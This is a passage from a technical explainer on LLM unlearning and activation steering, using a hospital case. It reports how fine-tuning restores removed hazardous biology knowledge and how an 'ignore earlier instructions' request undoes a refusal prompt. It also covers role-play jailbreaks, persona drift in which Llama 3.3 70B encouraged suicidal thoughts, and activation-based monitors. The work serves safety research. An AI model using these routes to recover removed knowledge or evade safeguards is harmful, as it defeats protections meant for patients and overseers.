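$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation and $c$ sets how strong the disruption is. On forget texts, later layers receive something close to noise. On retain texts, they receive roughly what they did before.

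Gradient ascent and NPO can run on forget texts alone, but they can badly damage knowledge the model should keep. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, used each method to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. A model retrained without the books scored 74.5 on questions about knowledge it should have kept. After gradient ascent or NPO alone, the unlearned models scored between 0 and 0.5 with each of three forget sets. With an added penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, they scored between 9 and 21.

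RMU needs a retain set as well as a forget set. A survey by the same group, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), notes that RMU protects only the kinds of activation that appear in the retain set. People without the original data commonly use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set.

The survey describes NPO experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, in which increasing the weight of the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and general ability. Forgetting got worse only when the weight was raised beyond a certain point.

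### Writing a forget set

The standard test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are fairly harmless themselves but close to hazardous subjects. WMDP also has forget sets, which are collections of documents about the knowledge to be removed. The one for biology has 24,453 documents. The datasets and questions together cost over $200,000, more than most outsiders could spend on one subject.

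Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write the forget set instead. The user supplies only the name of the subject. GPT-4o-mini divides it into 10 subfields and lists 20 points per subfield for each of four audiences, from primary school pupils to doctoral students. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences from these chapters make up the forget set.

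The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning. Guessing would give 25%. "Filtered" means passages that GPT-4o-mini picked from public text collections, and "keyword" means facts it listed when given only the subject's name. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breaking, and erasure of language memory (ELM) are two more unlearning methods. WikiText was the retain set throughout.

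| Model and method | Before | Expert set | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 67.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% | 56.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% | 26.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 71.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 39.6% | 51.3% |

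On Mistral, the textbook set came within four points of the expert set with every method. On Llama 3, it removed less knowledge than the expert set with RMU and RR, but more with ELM. Using the filtered text sometimes removed more than either set, but with serious side effects. With RR on Llama 3, it also cut the college medicine score from 63.0% to 27.6%, close to guessing.

Expert sets can also fail. Applying RR to Mistral with WMDP's cybersecurity set lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 50.2% to 3.7%. Using the textbook set instead left accuracy at 47.7% and removed slightly more cybersecurity knowledge.

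The synthetic textbook worked better than the novels for removing knowledge of Harry Potter. After RMU with excerpts from the novels, Llama 3 scored 36.8% on multiple-choice questions about them, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.3% to 20.6%. After RMU with the textbook, it scored 26.2% on the questions about the novels and 73.3% on GSM8K. This is probably because most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, and pushing a model away from ordinary English damages its other abilities. An outsider who wants a model to forget a book's contents may therefore not need a copy of the book, although this result doesn't show whether the model could still recite passages.

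Zhu and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability, using the WMDP questions themselves to measure forgetting. Someone without a ready-made test for the subject they are removing, such as the hospital, has to write one first and should keep some of the questions back for the final check.

### Forget sets written by the model itself

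A forget set written by another model may include things the target model never knew and leave out things it knows. Xu and colleagues' BiForget procedure therefore has the target model write its own. To remove a whole subject, the model lists relevant points and writes about each in several styles. The procedure then tries jailbreaks and keeps question-and-answer pairs to which the model gives unusually high probability, a sign that it may have memorised them. It stops when new text adds little variety.

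With RMU on Llama 3 8B, BiForget's set lowered the WMDP biology score to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the expert set. BiForget's set also preserved more of the model's MMLU score (62.7% against 59.1%). It contained 9,196 passages of 128 tokens, while the expert set had 24,453. BiForget's set did worse on cybersecurity, where unlearning with ELM left the score at 33.9%, compared with 27.1% for the expert set. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak knowledge of cybersecurity, since it answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly before unlearning.

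BiForget can also target individual statements by having the model rephrase each one, but this requires the statements themselves. On TOFU, it improved forgetting with all five methods tested. A statistical score for similarity to a retrained model rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with one method, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU.

Results for a single forget set depend heavily on tuning. Xu and colleagues also tested the textbook set with RMU on Llama 3 8B and got a WMDP score of 33.0%, compared with 49.2% for Zhu and colleagues. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the textbook and expert sets in Zhu's experiment, so an outsider should try several settings before attributing a poor result to the forget set.

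### How few texts are enough

Unlearning can work with a small forget set. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU and NPO on random samples of standard forget sets. A 5% sample worked about as well as the full set if training made more passes over it. RMU's usual setup for WMDP uses only the first 600 articles from the biology collection, so a 5% sample is 30 articles.

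With 1% of the forget set, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match the usual single pass over the whole set. Seventy passes over 1% take about 70% as many training steps as that single pass, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the number of different texts. Zhu and colleagues' RMU runs fit this pattern, since each lasted at most 100 steps, with four texts per step, and so used no more than 400 of the 20,000 sentences.

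Pal and colleagues found that keywords from the forget set account for much of the unlearning effect. If a few technical terms are enough to trigger the disruption, a model could fail a test because the questions contain those terms, but might still answer a question that describes the same procedure in everyday words. Models unlearned with small samples resisted jailbreaks about as well as other unlearned models, but may be more vulnerable to relearning.

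The hospital could therefore start with a few dozen good documents, but its test should include questions that avoid the subject's jargon. The hospital should also ask the questions in Portuguese, because *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven effects across languages as an open problem.

### Damage next to the removed subject

A retain set of Wikipedia articles contains little clinical medicine, so a model may lose medical knowledge along with the knowledge being removed. In Zhu and colleagues' results, RR with the expert biology set lowered Llama 3's score in college medicine from 63.0% to 43.0%. Its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 71.3%, and its score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, rose slightly, so a hospital that checked only arithmetic and trivia would have missed the medical loss. This loss isn't inevitable, since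 the same method and data lowered Mistral's score in medicine by just one point.

A broad exam can also miss the damage. When Zhu and colleagues removed cybersecurity from Mistral with RR and the textbook set, its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 57.4%, but its score on the computer security questions fell from 66.0% to 33.7%. College medicine supplies only about 1% of MMLU's questions, so if Llama 3's medicine score dropped to the level of guessing, its overall score would fall by about half a point. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier work that found such gaps by probing unlearned models for missing knowledge.

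Unlearning usually does the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers to retain examples changed more after unlearning when the examples' activations were closer to those of the forget set. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes models that still answer ordinary questions but become unreliable when a harmless question mentions something related to the removed subject. For example, a model might fail to answer a clinic's question about treating an infection correctly because the question names a virus from the forget set.

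Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that removing one entity, such as a person or brand, can damage a model's knowledge of other entities with no obvious connection to it, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. Checking only that the requested entity is gone won't reveal this damage, and the model may still answer questions about the other entities fluently but wrongly.

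The choice of retain set matters less for some methods than for others. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) replaced the original retain set with text from a single other field, such as social science. Most existing methods lost about 15 percentage points on the tasks they should have preserved, while the paper's own method still performed well on them.

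The hospital should fill its retain set with the medicine closest to the forbidden subject, such as diagnosing and treating viral infections, vaccination and hospital hygiene. It should then test the model on these topics with questions that aren't in the retain set. As the two sets become more similar, the two losses conflict more, and somebody would have to decide which facts belong in which set even with the original training data.

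### Matching a retrained model

None of these tests shows retrain equivalence, which means behaving like a model retrained without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that local methods, which use only gradients on the forget set, can't guarantee it. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when they run without a retain set.

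Developers train models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final weights, but a local method applies the same rule whatever the order was. Yu and colleagues prove the result for linear regression, where a model with weights $\theta$ predicts $x^\top\theta$ and has more weights than it needs to fit the data. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Each stage fits its data while staying close to the previous weights, so the two models end up slightly different.

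Both models then unlearn the same $k$ examples by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. If $\Delta_0$ is the initial difference between their weights and the rows of $X$ are the forget inputs, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\Big)^t \Delta_0$$

The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget examples grows exponentially. With one forget example of length 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, it grows by 10% per step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Gradient ascent pushes a prediction away from the right answer in proportion to its current error, so the prediction of the model that starts with the larger error moves away faster.

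Two unlearned models that keep moving apart can't both stay close to one retrained model. They also can't both stay close to separate retrained models, each trained in the matching order, because the distance between those retrained models is fixed and the unlearned models will eventually be further apart than that.

People rarely run gradient ascent for long, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether language models diverge early. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last, which produced four versions of each model. The ideal result of removing the refusals was therefore the same for all four versions, a model trained only on the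 other three datasets.

The team then made every version unlearn the refusals in the same way, and the versions diverged within a few steps. The table shows Qwen2.5 14B after one pass of gradient ascent, where a larger drop in log-probability means more forgetting.

| When the model learned the refusals | Drop in log-probability of refusals | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | +5.9 points |
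| Second | 1.37 | −7.5 points |
| Third | 2.70 | −22.5 points |
| Last | −0.86 | +0.7 points |

The effect on mathematics varied by 28 points depending on the order alone. This is partly because the versions forgot at different speeds, and the one that forgot the most also lost the most in mathematics. However, the effect also varied by 24 points across the versions of Llama 2 13B, all of which forgot only a little.

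In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in training. In the table, that version even became more likely to refuse. An outsider can't work out the training order by testing the model before unlearning, because some versions of the two smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions at that point but still diverged afterward.

The training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other wordings of an answer. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.2 3B learned two wordings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one. The other wording remained likely with four of the six training orders, while both wordings became unlikely with the remaining two.

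### Ways around the impossibility result

Yu and colleagues' result leaves three possible approaches, but outsiders lack something that each one requires. First, a method can use the retain set, but a guarantee would require the real set or good information about its distribution. A method that uses a general sample of web text instead falls outside the theorem, but that doesn't make it equivalent to retraining. Second, a developer can prepare for unlearning, for example by training on separate portions of the data and saving checkpoints, so that it has to repeat only part of the training later, but nobody can add this to a finished model. Third, a method could take the order of training into account, but developers seldom publish that order in enough detail.

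Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, offer a guarantee that holds under certain conditions. Their "proxies" are small statistical models, not substitute texts. One, $\hat p$, approximates how the correct label depends on the input in the full data, and the other, $\hat p_r$, does the same for the data without the forget set. The difference between them corrects the original classifier $f$:

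$$\ln q(y \mid x) = \ln f(y \mid x) + \eta\,\big[\ln \hat p_r(y \mid x) - \ln \hat p(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a picture shows a vehicle, while $\hat p$ gives 80% and $\hat p_r$ gives 40%. The corrected probability is 60% with $\eta = 1$ and 79% with $\eta = 0.5$.

Let $p_r$ be the ideal classifier's distribution, and let $D$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If

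$$D(p_r \,\Vert\, \hat p_r) \le D(p_r \,\Vert\, \hat p)$$

and $\eta$ stays below a limit that the user can calculate, then $D(p_r \Vert q) \le D(p_r \Vert f)$. In other words, if the retain proxy tracks the ideal model at least as well as the original proxy does, the correction won't move the classifier further from the ideal on average. This doesn't promise that the result will be close to the ideal, or that it will be good for any particular input.

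Dine and Furon tested the method on image classifiers. One of them sorted pictures into vehicles and animals and had to forget the airplanes in its training data. A classifier retrained without them, which is the ideal, still labelled 59.1% of those airplanes correctly because it had learned from other vehicles. The best corrected classifier came close, at 61.9%, while gradient ascent got 0%. Corrections worked less well on a network whose internal features carried less information.

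Dine and Furon fit the proxies to the retain set and also use it to check part of the condition. A simpler version needs only the numbers of retained and forgotten examples in each class. The mathematics also covers some methods for correcting a language model's outputs, but the experiments don't include any. The hospital could fit both proxies to public text, but it couldn't then verify that they satisfied the condition for the model's real training data.

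The hospital may not want retrain equivalence anyway. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without TOFU's forget set still answered a considerable share of the questions about it correctly, probably because the remaining examples were similar. If the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from the clinics, removal has failed if the model can guess that knowledge from related facts, however the model was trained.

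### How removed knowledge returns

Removed knowledge often comes back when somebody trains the model a little more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. The training doesn't have to involve the removed subject. In the paper's tests, models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on hazardous biology after fine-tuning on WikiText. A clinic that fine-tuned the hospital's model on its own letters could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

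This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch also suggests this, since it could often detect from a model's activations when a question was about an unlearned topic.

A model can behave almost exactly like one that was never taught a body of knowledge, yet relearn that knowledge much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. When they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. Its outputs had not revealed this difference, so a tester has to try to restore the knowledge to find out whether it is gone.

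Lee and colleagues used distillation to remove knowledge that unlearning only hides. They applied a standard unlearning method to suppress a model's Korean, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the result. The new model learned English but not the Korean still hidden in the first model. When it was later trained on Korean, in some cases it learned the language almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any.

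Training a new model from nothing is expensive. A variant called UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the computing power. Somebody had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as text to keep or forget.

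However, the repair also used unlabelled pretraining data, which outsiders don't have. They could use public text instead, but the new model would learn only the abilities that this text requires. The main experiments used models with 100 million parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, 60% of the cost of pretraining would be far beyond a hospital's budget.

*DUET* (2026) needs less computation and distils a set of instructions into the model. The teacher is the original model with a prompt that makes it refuse questions about the subject, and the student learns to respond in the same way without the prompt. On Harry Potter questions, the prompt alone cut a score for correct answers from 40.0 to 4.5, but a request to ignore earlier instructions raised it back to 37.6. For DUET, the same request raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows resistance to a prompt, but further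 training is a much stronger test. DUET also doesn't start the student from fresh or damaged weights, and starting that way made distillation effective in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### Filtering before training

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the subject out of the training data before the model learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their filter first identified the documents, about 8% of the pretraining set, that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology documents.

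The strong filter removed all of these documents. In a second version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss in other subjects. On questions that required judging complete answers instead of choosing from a list, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Circuit breaking, which the team applied to the unfiltered model for comparison, did slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

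The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as models treated with methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on WikiText didn't restore the knowledge either. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the tokens used to pretrain the models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training text to be harder to get than compute.

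Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The hospital would therefore need to check the documents its clinics' search system can retrieve, as well as the model.

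Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request.

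The experiments covered one subject and fairly small models without assistant training. The hospital can't filter the training data of a model it has downloaded, but it can choose a model whose developer says it filtered the data, then fine-tune a copy to see how quickly the hazardous knowledge appears. It should also test the model on infectious diseases, since a filter that removes pages for mentioning pathogens may remove some of the medical knowledge the clinics need.

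## Steering activations at run time

Suppose the hospital's model gives the right dose of a drug when asked, but agrees with any doctor who confidently suggests a different one. This is sycophancy, a general tendency rather than a single fact to edit or a subject to remove. Steering can change such a tendency without changing the weights. As the model runs, extra code alters the activations in one or more layers, usually by shifting them in a fixed direction, called the steering vector.

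An outsider can compute a steering vector from a few hundred short examples, without the training data, and can adjust or remove it at any time. But its effect varies between questions, a well-written prompt often works better, and steering for one trait can change others.

### Computing a steering vector

The usual method compares the model's activations on two sets of examples:

1. The staff write pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. In each pair here, a doctor suggests a wrong dose, and the answer either agrees or corrects it.
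2. They run every text through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token, such as the token that gives the answer.
3. They average the activations for each side and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{-}$$

Here $h_i^+$ comes from a text that shows the behaviour and $h_i^-$ from one that doesn't. The best-known version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses multiple-choice questions with one answer of each kind. A direction can also come from a weight difference, which requires the base model, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which requires far more text.

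### Adding, removing and capping

The simplest way to use the vector is to add a multiple of it to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Another way is to remove the part of the activation that lies along the vector. With $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$, the vector scaled to length 1, this is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Capping only acts on activations outside a normal range. To keep the component along $u$ from falling below a floor $\tau$, the code computes

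$$h' = h - u\,\min(h \cdot u - \tau,\ 0)$$

For example, if two activations have components of 1 and 5 along $u$, adding $-2u$ changes those components to $-1$ and 3. Removing the component sets both to 0. Setting a floor of 3 raises the first to 3 and leaves the second at 5.

Removing a component sets it to zero, with no strength to adjust. Zero may be an unusual value for the component, so *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant that instead sets it to its average on the examples without the behaviour.

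The user also has to choose the layer, the strength and the tokens to steer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried strengths of $-1$ and $+1$ in every layer of four models, then nine strengths from $-2$ to $2$ in the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, so a setting from one model is a poor guess for another. The same $\alpha$ can also be a small push in one layer and a large one in another, so it helps to divide the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations in the steered layer.

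Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) usually steers only the tokens after the user's instruction, while other methods steer every token. Siu and colleagues reject any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. This check takes little compute and rules out steering strengths that damage the model early in the search.

### How many examples are enough

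Suppose the true difference between the two averages has squared length 1, and the activations on each side have a total variance of 25, summed over all their dimensions. With $n$ examples a side, the error in each average has an expected squared length of $25/n$, so the error in their difference has $50/n$. If this error is spread over thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the true direction. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about

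$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 50/n}}$$

This gives 0.71 for 50 examples on each side and 0.95 for 500. The figures are illustrative, because the variance depends on the model, the layer and the behaviour. The hospital can estimate the variance from its own examples.

Matched pairs need fewer examples because subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two texts share. If the activations within a pair had a correlation of 0.8, 50 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.91.

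Published steering experiments use widely varying numbers of examples. Siu and colleagues found earlier studies that used as few as 12 prompts and others that used over 1,000, while Raj computed vectors from 204 to 900 pairs per behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a plain difference of means reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while several methods that learn a change to the model by gradient descent needed more examples.

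More examples reduce random error but don't correct a confound, a second difference that always accompanies the behaviour. If the sycophantic answer is option A in every pair, the average difference has one part for sycophancy and one for the letter A. If the two parts are equally long and at right angles, the cosine with the true sycophancy direction can't exceed 0.71, however many pairs the staff write from the same template. Five hundred examples a side would give 0.69, slightly worse than 50 a side without the confound.

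Alternating the letters fixes that problem, but the staff also have to think of less obvious ones. For example, if all their sycophantic answers are friendlier than the corrections, steering against sycophancy would also make the model curt. They can check for this by testing the vector on new pairs in which the friendlier answer corrects the doctor.

A common control, randomly swapping the two sides of the pairs before computing the vectors, doesn't detect confounds. When Raj did this, the new vectors had almost no effect. This shows that the original vectors depended on some consistent difference between the sides, but that difference could be a confound.

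The wording of the examples affects the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour often pointed in different directions, but no prompt type clearly worked best.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Each method had to make a Gemma 2 model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer out of 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept in broken sentences.

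| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (learns a low-rank change to activations) | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction by gradient descent) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. On the leaderboard on the code page for Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, HyperSteer, a network that produces a steering vector from a written description, averages 0.917 across two of the four combinations of model and layer. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two. The leaderboard lists prompting at 0.894 because its average covers all four.

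SAEs scored low partly because of how the benchmark chose their features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to help select and label SAE features, and came close to LoRA's score.

The concepts also came from automatic labels for SAE features, many of which describe particular words or topics. Making a model mention a topic is quite different from making it less sycophantic, so the ranking may not hold for behavioral traits.

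Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured the damage each did to other abilities, safety and fluency. On both Gemma 2 models they tested, any steering method that expressed the concepts better than prompting also had more side effects overall. The strongest method, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but it did more damage than prompting.

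### Using a direction as a detector

The same vector can also be used for monitoring, because a text with a high $h \cdot u$ probably contains the concept. *AxBench* first tested this on sets in which half the texts contained the concept, then added 3,600 texts without it, which lowered the share to about 1%. It measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts containing the concept that the detector flags).

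In layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.24 for SAE features, from 0.92 to 0.75 for a difference of means, and from 0.89 to 0.48 for a language model that read the texts.

Rarity alone can cause a fall this large because most alarms are false when true cases are rare, as with membership inference. A detector that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other texts has an F1 of 0.86 when half the texts are true cases, but only 0.24 when 1% are. To monitor for a rare fault, the hospital should test its detector on a sample where the fault is just as rare.

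### Why the effect varies

A steering vector that works on average can push many answers the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that all seven of their prompt types had a positive average effect, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. A hospital that steered its model to be less sycophantic and checked only the average effect could miss a group of questions on which steering had made the model more sycophantic.

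*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had reported similar problems in two models, using multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, that some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and that vectors often failed when the prompt changed.

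Two measurements on the examples help to predict whether a vector will work. One is how well the individual differences agree with the average:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-},\ v\big)$$

The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along $v$. Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions and found that steering was more reliable when either predictor was high. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the search for predictors to signal-to-noise ratios and the shapes of the two groups of activations.

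Low agreement may come from noise in the activations, which more examples can average out. It may also occur because the model has no single direction for the behaviour, as Braun suspects, in which case a more precise average won't help. The staff can calculate both measurements before steering, but the measurements don't replace a test on new questions.

### Results on new questions

Raj's November 2026 study is among the most careful tests of reliability, though its four models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Raj chose each layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions from the same source. Across 109 settings, the average effect held up very well, changing the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second.

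Steering was less effective on new subjects. Raj built sycophancy vectors from political questions and tested them on questions about language research, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and statistically clear in nine of those. Among nine cases in which the vector had clearly worked on its own subject, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large.

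The results for written answers differed even more from the multiple-choice results. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 4. The scores below are averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Not steered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
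| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

The sycophancy result is encouraging for the hospital. But a vector meant to reduce hallucination (making things up) slightly increased it. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences in score mean little. In 12 of 288 comparisons, Llama 3.1 also failed to finish at least one answer within 4,096 tokens, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

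Yang and colleagues tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, a difference-of-means vector added the concept to the output about as well as in English. But it reduced fluency by 0.58 points out of 2, compared with 0.26 in English, and relevance to the instruction by 0.61, compared with 0.27. Fluency hardly changed when the model was prompted for the concept instead. A hospital that checked only whether steering still reduced sycophancy in Portuguese could therefore miss that the answers had become harder to read.

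### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which require only a written description of a trait instead of hundreds of handwritten examples. An automated procedure elicits answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. Adding a negative multiple of the vector to the activations can suppress an unwanted trait that fine-tuning introduced. The vector can also be used to monitor the trait.

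Some traits are hard to steer. In *PERSONA* (2026), which combines several trait vectors, steering towards one antisocial trait raised its score only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, apparently because of the model's safety training. Other risky combinations of traits did make the model less safe.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the assistant character. They told three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The team averaged the activations for each role, then calculated the direction by subtracting the average over all roles from the model's normal average. They used only prompts and text the models generated, so an outsider with the weights could repeat the process.

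The models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Drift doesn't always lead to harm, since a model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant end as one playing a demon. But the further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

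To limit drift, Lu and colleagues capped the activations with the formula above. They set the floor $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which is roughly the assistant's average. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

This reduced harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same kinds of test, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

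A floor set in English may be wrong for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English for Qwen3-32B don't transfer. If the model's normal Portuguese answers lie below the English floor, capping will alter all of them. If they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before the cap acts. The hospital would have to measure the normal range separately in each language.

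### Damage to other abilities

In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions. Raj therefore set a limit on the loss of accuracy before choosing the steering strength. Raj accepted a setting only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests, covering general knowledge, science and common sense.

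With the 1-point limit, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, 9 passed both the behaviour and accuracy checks on new questions. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed both, and with the 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did.

Passing the strictest limit depends partly on the size of the test, because the confidence interval can include a loss of more than 1 point even when accuracy hasn't changed. To show that the loss is under 1 point, the hospital would need more test questions or weaker steering.

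The 3-point limit also protects only the abilities that the tests measure. The settings Raj chose under this limit lowered scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 10 points on average. Each score came from 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, but an average drop that large is a serious concern for a model that calculates doses.

### Damage to safety

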